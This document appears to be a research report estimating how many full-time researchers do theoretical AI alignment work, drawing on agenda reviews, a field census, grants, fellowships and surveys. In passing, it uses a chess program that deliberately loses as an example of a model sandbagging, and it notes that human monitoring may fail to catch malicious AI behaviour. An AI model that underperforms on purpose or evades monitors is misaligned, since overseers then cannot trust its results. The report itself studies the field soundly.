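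Reclassification is less likely to be the full explanation for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center has no entry of its own in 2025, but its name appears under character training, which tries to shape the personality of language models and is largely experimental. Caspar Oesterheld, whom the compilers listed under the Center in 2024, appears under the theory of multi-agent alignment in 2025. Some of the original 15 FTEs may really have left theoretical work, but the reviews don't show how many.

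Formal verification probably grew. It shows the clearest sign of growth on the 2023 theory list, though the compilers no longer call it theory. Its two plans had about 6 FTEs between them in 2023, and the later ranges of 10–50 and 10–100 both start above that. Some of the increase comes from combining agendas, because the later entries cover a wider group of researchers.

Other conceptual work was never listed under "Theory". Mild optimisation, the attempt to design AI that settles for a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best possible one, had "2?" FTEs in 2023, no figure in 2024 and 10–50 in 2025. At 10 FTEs, it would be almost as large as the whole 2025 theory section.

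The compilers also tag many agendas by approach, but the "maths/philosophy" tag doesn't cover all conceptual research. In 2024 they tagged both Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Wentworth's natural abstractions as "cognitive", which they define as understanding algorithms. A count based on the "maths/philosophy" tag would therefore leave out both, though almost any definition of conceptual alignment research would include them.

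### Comparing like with like

The fairest comparison uses the same list of work in every year, wherever the compilers put it. There are several ways to do that.

| What the total includes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under "Theory", as published | 67–71 | 34.5–195.5 | 14–73 |
| "Theory" without cooperation, verification, Conjecture or hierarchical agency | 24–28 | 12.5–75.5 | 14–73 |
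| "Theory" plus multi-agent work, verification and Conjecture, under any heading | 67–71 | 45.5–255.5 | 64–238 |
| The three agendas with a figure in every year | 7 | 5–23 | 5–23 |

The second row is the closest to the narrow definition. It starts at 24–28, and the 2025 range extends from well below that to far above it, which is too wide to show growth or decline. The apparent fall from about 70 no longer appears. The 2025 figure excludes agent foundations because that entry is blank. Adding the census's 5 FTEs for Dovetail would make the range 19–78.

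In the third row, the 2023 total is close to the bottom of the 2025 range, so growth looks more likely than decline. The row roughly matches the broad definition, but its totals aren't strictly comparable because the multi-agent heading includes groups that weren't under "Theory" in 2023. One is the AI Objectives Institute, which the first edition listed separately with 7 researchers.

The last row has the strictest match but is the least informative. It covers the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory, which had 7 FTEs in 2023. If they had grown by 20% a year, the compilers' figure for the whole field, they would have had about 10 by 2025. The range of 5–23 includes both 7 and 10, so we can't tell even from these three agendas whether theory grew as fast as the rest of the field.

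### Following the names

The compilers also give "some names" for each agenda, which show who came and went better than the ranges do. Excluding the cooperation entries, the 2024 theory section lists 47 different people and the 2025 section lists 41, 20 of whom were also in the 2024 section.

The other 27 people from 2024 mostly belonged to agendas that the compilers had dropped or moved. At least seven of them appear elsewhere in the 2025 edition. Kulveit, Ngo and Andrew Critch are listed under multi-agent work, and Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens, previously under causal models, are listed under Google DeepMind. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud moved from shard theory to an experimental training method. The compilers had already noted in 2024 that shard theory had become more empirical, so Turner and Cloud seem to have changed what they work on. The multi-agent researchers may be doing the same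 work under a different label.

The 21 additions aren't all new to the field either. Abram Demski, listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, had spent years at MIRI. Seven others are listed under asymptotic guarantees, an agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute. McAleese's census puts each organisation in a single category, so it has nobody from the institute under theory. The main advantage of an agenda review over a census is that it can identify 5 to 10 theorists inside a large institute.

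The 2025 review lists six theory agendas outside the census's four theoretical organisations, and the lower ends of their FTE estimates add up to 10. Adding these to the census's narrow count of 12 FTEs gives 22, which is a more plausible minimum if the lower ends are right and the compilers haven't counted the same work under two agendas.

The number of names isn't a reliable measure of FTEs, though. In 2024 the learning-theoretic agenda had two names and 3 FTEs, while boundaries had five names and half an FTE. Because the ratio varies so much, a drop from 47 names to 41 could accompany either a rise or a steep fall in research time.

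### Work without a manifesto

The compilers say they miss some kinds of research. In 2024 they wrote that using agendas as the unit excludes exploratory work, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". In 2025 they said they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone could already write a paper about. They also concentrated on papers and blog posts, and mostly ignored private documents and chat servers.

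These filters probably remove more theoretical work than experimental work. An experiment on a current model can produce a paper within months, whereas a theorist may spend a year or two working out the right question. Suppose a theorist starts in January 2023 and publishes nothing until a research programme in 2025. The theorist's work would be missing from the 2023 and 2024 reviews and appear as a new agenda in 2025, so a reader would think the theorist had just joined the field.

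Established groups can have the same problem. According to its 2023 entry, ARC had published nothing that year, and the entry is also one of the two theory entries without a usable FTE figure. Conjecture dropped out of the numbered entries in 2025 because it had no public output, although the compilers say it was still active. The review can therefore stop counting a group's FTEs even if its staff hasn't shrunk.

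The reviews also have a bias in the opposite direction, toward people who post on the Alignment Forum. The compilers go through the forum, and for 2025 they processed every post there. In 2024 they had warned that academic work was harder to find. A theorist who posts regularly on the forum is therefore more likely to appear than a philosopher who publishes in journals and never uses the term "AI safety".

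The compilers searched more widely with each edition, and they attribute the rising number of links partly to looking harder. This distorts the trend more than a constant bias would. Some theorists who first appear in the 2025 edition were probably already active in 2023, so the number of theorists could have fallen even if the count held steady across the three editions.

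## Who counts as working on alignment theory?

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, who both work on AI safety, told their colleagues in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment. They were responding to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was directly trying to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They listed ARC, probably Sequent (an organisation announced the day before), parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently, and ended the list with two question marks. They wrote that most of the community does more indirect work, such as evaluations, policy, and control (limiting the damage that a misaligned system could do).

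Nguyen and Barnett later decided that their title, "Almost nobody is working on alignment", was needlessly provocative, and changed it to the much narrower "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". In a note added to the post, they accepted that much, and perhaps all, of the other safety work is also ultimately aimed at aligned superintelligence. They left the list unchanged and said they had no strong opinion on exactly where to draw the line.

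Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, almost certainly wrote the most detailed reply, since a later commenter on *PSA* attributes its argument to him. He called the post a significant overstatement and estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. His count included people who study how models generalise from their training, people who work on supervising AI systems, and interpretability researchers.

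Christiano didn't explain how he got this number. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, that is between a third and two thirds of the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 census. His number can't include everybody who tunes models at AI companies, because Arb Research puts that work alone at over 500 FTEs.

The two sides partly agreed, despite their different headline numbers. Christiano also thought that incremental improvements get much more investment than methods designed to scale indefinitely, and that many researchers underrate the more scalable work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He objected mainly to the claims that incremental work isn't alignment research and that it won't help.

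Neither "almost nobody" nor "a few hundred" is an estimate of how many people do conceptual research. Someone can work directly on superintelligence by running experiments, and a philosopher can write about alignment without trying to solve it.

### Objections to the list

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its current work as theoretical research on producing formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which is itself a kind of interpretability. One commenter on *PSA* asked why Nguyen and Barnett counted people working on this ambitious and speculative version of interpretability but not people building on methods already in use. The commenter suspected that any contact with the most advanced current models disqualified someone.

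ARC's version differs from most interpretability research. Suppose a chess program sometimes loses on purpose. An interpretability researcher would usually look inside the network for something a person could recognise as a goal. ARC's method would analyse the network to estimate the program's chance of winning, using less computation than playing many games, and the estimate would be lower for games the program was going to throw. Christiano told a reader that the method would never produce a statement like "the model isn't trying". ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks well enough to make such estimates.

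But some other interpretability researchers are nearly as ambitious, and Christiano calls their approach "quite similar to ARC's agenda". He thinks people should analyse the two in the same way. If he is right, a list that includes ARC should include those researchers too, so the commenter had a point.

The list also included some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge assess answers that would otherwise be too hard to check. Another commenter said that debate clearly doesn't scale indefinitely. Debate also only generates rewards for training, and the commenter argued that good rewards don't align a model without a further technique or dubious assumptions. On this view, if debate counts, then a lot of other work on current methods should too.

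A third commenter suggested a rationale for the list but was unsure how much of it to believe. On this view, what works on current models may tell researchers little about superintelligence. People who want to improve current models will also tend to choose methods that don't scale, because the easiest gains now depend on the model being weak. One example is human monitoring, which Christiano writes that even optimists expect to fail eventually, when humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Another participant added that nobody can test a method on a superintelligence without first building one, which might be fatal.

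This is a reasonable argument for separating scalable methods from the rest. But it doesn't justify the list as written, since that distinction would probably put debate in the wrong group. Nor is it a reason to separate theory from experiment. A researcher can run experiments in pursuit of a fully scalable method, or prove theorems about a method that will eventually fail.

Readers also pointed out omissions. Members of CORAL and AE Studio said their organisations work on alignment, and others suggested Softmax and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One commenter quoted Rob Bensinger as saying MIRI still has "a very small alignment research team", although McAleese's census lists no technical researchers at MIRI after 2024. Nguyen and Barnett didn't name CORAL, Dovetail or Orthogonal, the three active agent foundations groups in the census, which together have 8 of its 12 theoretical FTEs.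 They may have counted these groups among the scattered people.

### Five tests

The participants were using at least five different tests, often without saying which:

- *Method*: whether the work is mainly theory or mainly experiment
- *Target*: whether it concerns superintelligence or current models
- *Aim*: whether the researchers want a method that works at any level of capability, or an incremental improvement
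- *Self-description*: what the researchers say they work on
- *Employer*: what kind of organisation they work for

People easily confuse how alignment research is done with which systems it is meant for. One commenter on *PSA* thought that theoretical alignment was "in a slump" because it was hard to see how it fitted with large language models, and contrasted it with applied work on current models. Christiano replied that ARC is a counterexample, because its work is theoretical but it plans to apply its methods to language models. He added that incremental work naturally looks more attractive as AI improves, because the practical problems of the day get closer to the ones people worried about all along. The commenter gave no count of theorists to support the impression of a slump.

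The target test and the aim test can also give different answers. Another commenter asked whether Nguyen and Barnett meant techniques that would work on AI of any capability or techniques for the earliest superintelligent systems. The earliest systems might be much easier to align, and aligning them might be enough if they then had time to work out how to align their successors. Debate research could pass the target test for this reason and still fail the aim test.

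A stricter version of the aim test would count only researchers who have a plan for solving alignment, which would leave very few people in the census. One participant wanted to call work that might help somebody else solve alignment "meta-alignment", and put Google DeepMind's interpretability team in that category, along with much of the work at Anthropic, Truthful AI and Redwood Research (a nonprofit known for its work on control).

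Counting by target alone includes a lot of experimental work. Arb Research tags some agendas by how bad a situation they are meant to handle. It applies the "worst-case" tag to reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's internal algorithms piece by piece, which has an estimated 100–200 FTEs. A worst case isn't quite the same as superintelligence, but a count that used this tag would include, from this one agenda, at least eight times as many people as the census's theoretical groups have.

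Self-description has a similar problem. AE Studio says it works on alignment, and Arb Research counts 15 FTEs on AE Studio's agenda, more than the census's entire narrow total. But that agenda is mostly finding neglected ideas and testing them empirically. Self-description also misses academics who do relevant theory under other names.

Classifying researchers by method suits conceptual research best, since the definition refers to what the work produces, but it is slow because somebody has to look at each researcher's output. McAleese classified them by employer, which is much quicker and was probably the only practical option for one person covering almost 70 organisations.

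### Four hard cases

The table shows whether four groups or people would count as alignment theorists under each test. Some of the answers are debatable.

| Case | Method | Target | Aim | Self-description | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timaeus | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's asymptotic guarantees | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No |
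| Steven Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) passes every test. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for people applying to work with the group, describes most of the available projects as primarily theoretical and a smaller number as involving some experiments. ARC's aim is also unusually strict, in that it rejects any algorithm if its researchers can think of a plausible way for it to eventually break down. This lets them rule out most ideas on paper, but they accept that they may miss methods that would work on realistic models.

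Even so, ARC is in the narrow count because of how McAleese labelled it. MATS tags all of ARC's mentors with both "Interpretability" and "Theoretical Alignment and Formal Methods". If McAleese had chosen interpretability for ARC, the narrow total would have been 8 FTEs instead of 12.

The census counts Timaeus, with 8 FTEs, under interpretability. Timaeus studies how structure develops inside a network during training, using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The papers that Arb Research lists for this agenda range from pure mathematics to experiments on small networks. Simplex, with 2 FTEs, is also hard to classify. It looks for geometric patterns in how networks represent information, and the compilers point readers from its agenda to natural abstractions, which they class as theory. A fair count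 of alignment theory would probably include part of each group's time.

The employer test fails most clearly for the UK AI Security Institute's work on asymptotic guarantees. The work consists of proofs, so its method is theoretical, and the results needn't concern any particular current model. But McAleese classified the whole institute under evaluations. The institute's name doesn't help with counting by self-description either, because it mentions security and not alignment.

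Byrnes fails the employer test for a different reason. McAleese gave him his own row and category, "Brain-like AGI safety", which is outside the narrow definition, but his work is conceptual by almost any standard. Arb Research lists two of his essays under the safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward). One calls for a new field devoted to designing reward functions, and the other argues that a prominent proposal for training future agents has an unsolved alignment problem.

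Under the employer test, these four cases contribute 4 FTEs, all from ARC. Under the method test, they contribute 10 to 15 FTEs without Timaeus: 4 from ARC, 5 to 10 from the institute by Arb Research's estimate, and 1 from Byrnes. Counting all of Timaeus as theory raises the total to 18 to 23.

### Narrow and broad totals for 2025

The same choice matters for the whole field. The table starts with the narrow definition and adds other groups from the 2025 census a few at a time. The broad definition includes everything down to Byrnes. The table then adds Timaeus and Simplex, which not everyone would include.

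| Groups added | FTEs added | Running total | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal (narrow definition) | 12 | 12 | 2.0% |
| ACS and PIBBSS (interdisciplinary research) | 10 | 22 | 3.6% |
| Vincent Conitzer's group and Softmax (multi-agent work) | 11 | 33 | 5.5% |
| Meaning Alignment Institute (theories of value) | 3 | 36 | 6.0% |
| Steven Byrnes (broad definition) | 1 | 37 | 6.1% |
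| Timaeus and Simplex | 10 | 47 | 7.8% |

The broad total is about three times the narrow one. Insiders' corrections to individual rows of the census were much smaller, at 25% to 80%. Switching from the narrow definition one year to the broad one the next would make the field appear to triple even if nobody's work had changed, and the opposite switch would make it appear to fall by about two thirds.

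The figure of 37 counts every FTE in the added rows as theoretical, but some of the people at these organisations probably run experiments or organise programmes for other researchers. If only half of the 25 added FTEs are theoretical, the broad total is 24 or 25, about 4% of the field.

The table leaves out some theorists. Counting 5 to 10 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute as theory instead of evaluations would raise the last running total from 47 to between 52 and 57. The total for the field would stay at 604, since the census already includes these people, and theory's share would be around 9%. The percentage depends heavily on the definition, but conceptual research is a small part of the field under every definition used here.

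### One category per organisation

McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category, which leaves out theorists who work at organisations that mostly do something else. The census would count a company with 25 interpretability researchers and 5 theorists as 30 FTEs of interpretability and none of theory. If the five theorists left to start a nonprofit, the count of theorists would rise by five even if their research stayed the same.

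If one of Dovetail's 5 FTEs moved to Google DeepMind and kept proving the same theorems, the narrow total would fall from 12 to 11. A shift of theorists from small nonprofits to large laboratories would therefore look like a decline in theory.

Four large organisations account for much of the possible undercount:

| Organisation | FTEs in the census | The single category |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | Evaluations |
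| Anthropic | 40 | Interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Miscellaneous technical research |
| OpenAI | 15 | Safety of large language models |

Together they have 135 FTEs, or 22% of the field, and none of them count as theory. If one in eleven of these FTEs were theory work, the narrow total would double. The institute's 5 to 10 FTEs on asymptotic guarantees would alone make up much of that increase.

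Some theorists also appear to work at the companies, though nobody has counted them. Nguyen and Barnett mention agent foundations work at Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group, which works on causal models of agents, among the company's safety teams. At Anthropic, the compilers name Joseph Carlsmith and Ben Levinstein, both philosophers by training. The list doesn't show how people divide their time, and a philosopher at an AI company may spend most of the week on current models.

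The rule can also occasionally inflate the count of theorists. The census counts all 4 of ARC's FTEs as theoretical, although some of ARC's projects involve experiments. But this overcount can be at most 12 FTEs, the total size of the theoretical groups, while the four large organisations where the count could miss theorists have 135 FTEs. The census therefore very likely undercounts theorists overall.

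Giving each person several labels keeps theorists from being missed but leads to double counting. MATS gives Christiano five labels and the four other ARC mentors two each, so five people have 13 labels. All five would appear in a count of theorists and again in a count of interpretability researchers. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the annual review, also warns that its categories overlap substantially.

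A better method would split each organisation's FTEs between categories according to how its researchers spend their time. That would be fairly easy for ARC, which has a handful of researchers and publishes a clear description of its projects. It would be harder for Google DeepMind, because McAleese would have to estimate how 30 FTEs divide among several teams, and that total is already a rough estimate.

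## How are independent and part-time researchers counted?

Nobody counts independent and part-time researchers directly now that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has dropped the earlier census's row for people outside organisations. Anyone who wants a fuller number has to piece it together from grants, fellowships, conferences and forum posts, none of which records how much time people spend on research.

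This gap matters more for theory than for experiments because theorists need little equipment. MATS (2026) offers fellows on its autumn programme a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing. Someone proving theorems needs the stipend but hardly any of the computing budget, so a small grant, savings or free evenings can be enough to do the work.

Some of the missing people have substantial funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants recommended to the funder Jaan Tallinn, including $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell, $202,000 for James Payor and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. None of the four has a row in the 2025 census, even though Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Natural Latents*. If all four do conceptual work, counting each as one FTE would raise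 the census's narrow total from 12 to 16. They can't all be added to the minimum of 22 from combining the census with the agenda review, because that figure already includes Wentworth and Lorell's agenda.

### Dovetail: five names and two FTEs

The census lists Dovetail Research at 5 FTEs. The agenda review first listed it at "1–10", but Dovetail's leader, Alex Altair, had that changed to 2, the average over 2024. He also asked the compilers to add a fifth name.

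Dovetail's *Contributors* page also lists five people: Altair, Alfred Harwood (who has a physics PhD), two undergraduates and a master's student. McAleese relied partly on team pages, so the census's 5 FTEs may be a headcount.

Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) shows how many hours of work a headcount can represent. Altair had a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, and took on four fellows for about three months. By mid-February 2025 he had paid them about $24,000 at $25 an hour, for a total of about 960 hours.

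If a full-time year is 1,920 hours (48 weeks of 40 hours), the fellows worked half time on average. Together they supplied 2 FTEs during the fellowship, or 0.5 FTE averaged over a year.

Altair's figure of 2 full-time equivalents for 2024 must include work outside the fellowship. If he worked full time, everyone else supplied about 1,920 hours that year, twice the hours the fellowship had paid for by February. The remaining hours presumably came from an unpaid project that Altair led at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, and from a future fellow whom he paid with his own money before the grant arrived. Neither would appear in a grant database.

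In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, Dovetail (2025) then advertised for roughly four to six people to join Altair and Harwood for 10 weeks, working half to full time. Some posts could be extended to a year. Applications closed on 15 September 2025, so these recruits had probably not started when McAleese published the census that month.

| What someone might count at Dovetail | Result |
|---|---|
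| People on the contributors page | 5 |
| FTEs in the 2025 census | 5 |
| Altair's average for 2024 | 2 FTEs |
| Fellows on the first paid fellowship | 4 people |
| Those fellows' time, during the three months | 2 FTEs |
| Those fellows' time, averaged over a year | 0.5 FTE |
| Leaders and fellows planned in September 2025 | 6–8 people |
| The same plan, averaged over a year | 2.4–8 FTEs |

The last row assumes that both leaders work full time. The low end assumes four half-time fellows who leave after 10 weeks, and the high end assumes six full-time fellows who all stay for a year. A census figure of 5 is possible for the year that followed, but 2 is better supported for 2024. Using 2 instead of 5 for this small group would lower the narrow total by a quarter, from 12 to 9.

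The count also depends on whether learning is treated as research. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) left out people who were still building their skills. Altair wrote that his fellows, like the people on his earlier camp project, spent most of their three months getting up to speed. The 80,000 Hours rule would therefore exclude most of their 960 hours. By late 2025 Dovetail had put the learning period at about six weeks, leaving only four weeks for research in a 10-week fellowship.

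McAleese dates Dovetail to 2022, so the constant-size rule counts 5 FTEs there that year. But Altair had been doing research for only about three years by early 2025, and he adopted the name Dovetail around the time of the first fellowship. Those 5 FTEs were probably one person in his first year of research.

### What grant records leave out

LTFF's grants should be a useful but incomplete source for counting independent theorists. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, says the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to pay one person for eight and a half months at $60,000 a year. Only some of the grants went to alignment theory, and the public database doesn't include all of them. In Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the managers said they had made anonymous grants in that round and could also refer applicants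 to private donors who didn't need to report anything publicly.

The record also ends in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund would close, and some of them planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. EA Funds has started a separate Transformative AI Fund. A researcher who moved from the LTFF to one of these other funders would appear, in the LTFF database alone, to have left the field.

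Other records are hard to match to people. Manifund, a platform for small charitable grants, lists $15,000 for the "Groundless Alignment Residency 2025", but the title doesn't show how many residents there were or how long they stayed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names some individuals but pays them through charities. Wentworth's and Lorell's grants both go to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also has a much larger grant of its own. Anyone who sorted the list by receiving charity would miss both researchers.

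It's also easy to count the same money twice, because the fund's recommended totals include money it has already paid out. Payor had an earlier "speculation grant" of $210,000 and a final recommendation of $202,000, but received $210,000, not $412,000.

### Turning a grant into FTEs

Converting a grant into research time takes two steps:

- Person-years = grant ÷ yearly cost of one researcher
- Average FTEs while the money lasts = person-years × 12 ÷ months covered

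In 2021 LTFF gave Adam Shimi, who proposed the split between conceptual and applied alignment research, $60,000 for a year of independent work. That is one person-year, or one FTE over 12 months. Altair's grant was also $60,000, but it helped support four fellows. At $25 an hour, a full-time year costs $48,000, so the whole grant could pay for 1.25 person-years. That is an average of 2.5 FTEs if the money lasted six months, or 1.25 if it lasted a year.

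How much work $60,000 supports depends heavily on the assumed yearly cost. The table shows the amount at four costs, first with no unpaid work and then with one unpaid hour for every two paid hours. The two higher costs are illustrative.

| Yearly cost of a researcher | Paid person-years | With unpaid work |
|---|---|---|
| $48,000 (Dovetail's hourly rate) | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| $60,000 (Shimi's grant, or 12 months of the MATS stipend) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
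| $100,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $150,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The highest answer is almost five times the lowest. Assuming one unpaid hour for every two paid ones isn't extreme. Altair wrote that it wasn't clear whether he should report a salary for himself, since LTFF let him keep the whole grant as pay but he was spending it on other people. If he worked full time during the three-month fellowship, he added 0.25 person-years to the fellows' 0.5, which is the same one-to-two ratio.

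Converting grant money into person-years can also overstate the amount of research done. Altair paid some people for services other than research, and his fellows worked fewer hours than he had planned. Converting the full $60,000 on the day of the award would give 1.25 person-years, but the fellows had supplied only 0.5 by mid-February.

The larger 2025 grants are even harder to convert into headcounts because they have no stated end date. Wentworth, Lorell and Payor have $690,000 between them. At $100,000 a year, that pays for 6.9 person-years, but the list names only three people. They might have assistants, they might be paying themselves more than $100,000, or the money might last more than two years. If it covers only the three of them, it comes to $230,000 each for one year or $115,000 each per year for two. These records are probably best used as evidence that three people were doing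 funded research, since the amounts are a poor guide to how many others worked with them.

### Fellowships, conferences and forum authors

Fellowships have fixed start and end dates, but adding up their headcounts exaggerates the amount of research because each fellowship is short. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* thought that MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. If each worked full time for 10 weeks, the length of the current programme, that would be about 6.5 FTEs over the year. Only some of that work would be theory. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and its subjects include security, governance and biosecurity.

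People also go from one programme to the next. Harwood took part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024, became a Dovetail contributor, and by September 2025 was running Dovetail's fellowship with Altair, who had been a MATS scholar and a fellow at MIRI. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) lists three Iliad programmes: a theory conference in the first week of August, a three-week course starting the following Monday, and a three-month fellowship starting in September. Adding up the three attendance lists would count a newcomer who attended all of them three times in about four months.

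Iliad's conferences give some idea of how many people are interested in theory. The organisers expected more than 100 people at both ILIAD (2024) and ILIAD (2025). Iliad's *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) gives a planned size of 150 to 200 for August 2026. These are planned sizes, not attendance counts. The published topics had also widened by 2026 to include debate and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check), so the higher number isn't good evidence that there are more conceptual researchers.

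A smaller meeting is closer to the narrow definition. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, on subjects such as decision theory and world models. That is almost three times the census's 12 FTEs, but both numbers could be right, because 35 people who each spent a third of their time on agent foundations would supply about 12 FTEs. Some attendees may do much less than that, and some full-time theorists will not have attended.

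Counting forum authors includes people with no grant, fellowship or travel money, but one post may represent a weekend's work or a year's. In 2022 McAleese fitted a curve to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got about 80 authors with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of these authors had posted only once. Wentworth was the outlier at the high end of his chart.

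Counting papers instead would miss even more people. Dovetail's first four fellows wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch already have marks.

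For researchers, the first list might be people with grants and the second people who post on a forum. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of names on each list and *m* the number of names on both. If being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other, the share of grant recipients who post (*m*/*n*₁) should be about the same as the share of all researchers who post (*n*₂/*N*). Rearranging gives an estimate of the total, *N*:

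*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose there are really 100 theorists, and each list has a 50% chance of including any one of them. Each list then has about 50 names, and about 25 people are on both. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is correct, even though the two lists together have only 75 different names.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the theorists are well known and have an 80% chance of being on each list, while the other half have a 20% chance.

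| | 50 well-known theorists | 50 little-known theorists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a grant | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Post on the forum | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

Each list still has 50 names, but the overlap has risen from 25 to 34. The estimate falls to 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, which is 26 below the true total of 100. The overlap is large because the same prominent people are on both lists, although a large overlap normally suggests that the lists include nearly everybody. This could realistically happen in alignment theory, since a researcher with popular posts probably finds it easier to get a grant, and a grant gives them more time to write posts.

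Other pairs of lists would make *N* too high because they overlap too little. People with a salary from an organisation have less need of a personal grant, so few will appear on both a list of employees and a list of individual grants. Failing to recognise the same person on both lists has the same effect. One of Dovetail's contributors appears on its site only as "Daniel C", and many people post under pseudonyms. The method also misses anyone who has no chance of being on either list, such as a philosopher who lives on a university salary and never uses the forum.

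In real data for alignment theory, the two lists can overlap so little that changing one name halves the estimate. Suppose the first list is the census's four narrow groups. The second is five recipients of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants: Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, the Eisenstat programme and CORAL, which received $140,000. Only CORAL is on both lists, so the formula gives 4 × 5 / 1 = 20 groups or solo researchers. If the fund had supported Dovetail instead of Payor, the overlap would have been two and the estimate 10.

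## What do surveys and publication counts add?

Surveys and publication counts can include people whom lists of organisations leave out. But they don't provide a headcount of conceptual researchers, and the main surveys of alignment researchers don't report what share do conceptual work. According to the publication counts in *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the 2020 percentage may rest on as few as six papers.

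### What the surveys cover

The closest thing to a survey of the whole field is *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which covered about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the Alignment Forum. The survey asked about their roles, personalities and opinions, including how promising they found different research directions. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theory lowest. The write-up has no figures for what the respondents worked on themselves.

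A low rating for theory doesn't mean that few respondents were theorists. Someone can think theory is the most promising approach and still run evaluations because that's where the jobs are. "Theory" was also a loose label. Berg and colleagues thought it probably covered AE Studio's own neglected approaches, although much of that work is experimental.

Some theorists did respond. The employers that respondents named include FOCAL, the Causal Incentives Working Group and Formalizing Boundaries, whose work the 2023 shallow review put under theory. ARC, CORAL, Orthogonal and MIRI are missing from the list, though naming an employer was optional.

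It also isn't clear how many respondents were researchers in the usual sense. In the comments on AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, a reader asked whether taking an introductory course was enough to qualify, and the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* defines eligible respondents as those with current grant funding. The donations totaled $3,720, which corresponds to 93 people, about three quarters of the sample. Some of the others may have been eligible but answered after the donations stopped in March.

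The nearest thing to a question about research area is on the application form for the MATS fellowship. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for the summer 2026 programme. MATS asked them which research tracks interested them, and they could tick several.

| Track ticked | Applicants | Share of applicants | Offers | Share of offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
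| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% |

The 31% for theory is much higher than the 2% in McAleese's 2025 census, but applicants could tick a box without committing to the work, and they ticked 1.6 on average. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who hadn't ticked "Empirical", so at least 17 of the 36 successful applicants interested in theory had ticked both. That leaves at most 19, or 15% of offers, who wanted theory without experiments. The table doesn't show how many of them went on to do theoretical work.

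MATS has also surveyed its former fellows, but the published results cover jobs and publications, not research areas. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on "AI alignment/control" and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One described their work as "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI, but nobody counted how many others did similar work. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies, and MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

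Interviews with employers help measure demand for conceptual researchers. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, funders and other prominent people in the field. They distinguished "Iterators", strong experimenters, from "Connectors", conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments. Most organisations wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors, though plenty of aspiring Connectors were applying to training programmes. In 23 further interviews in late 2025, MATS found that employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

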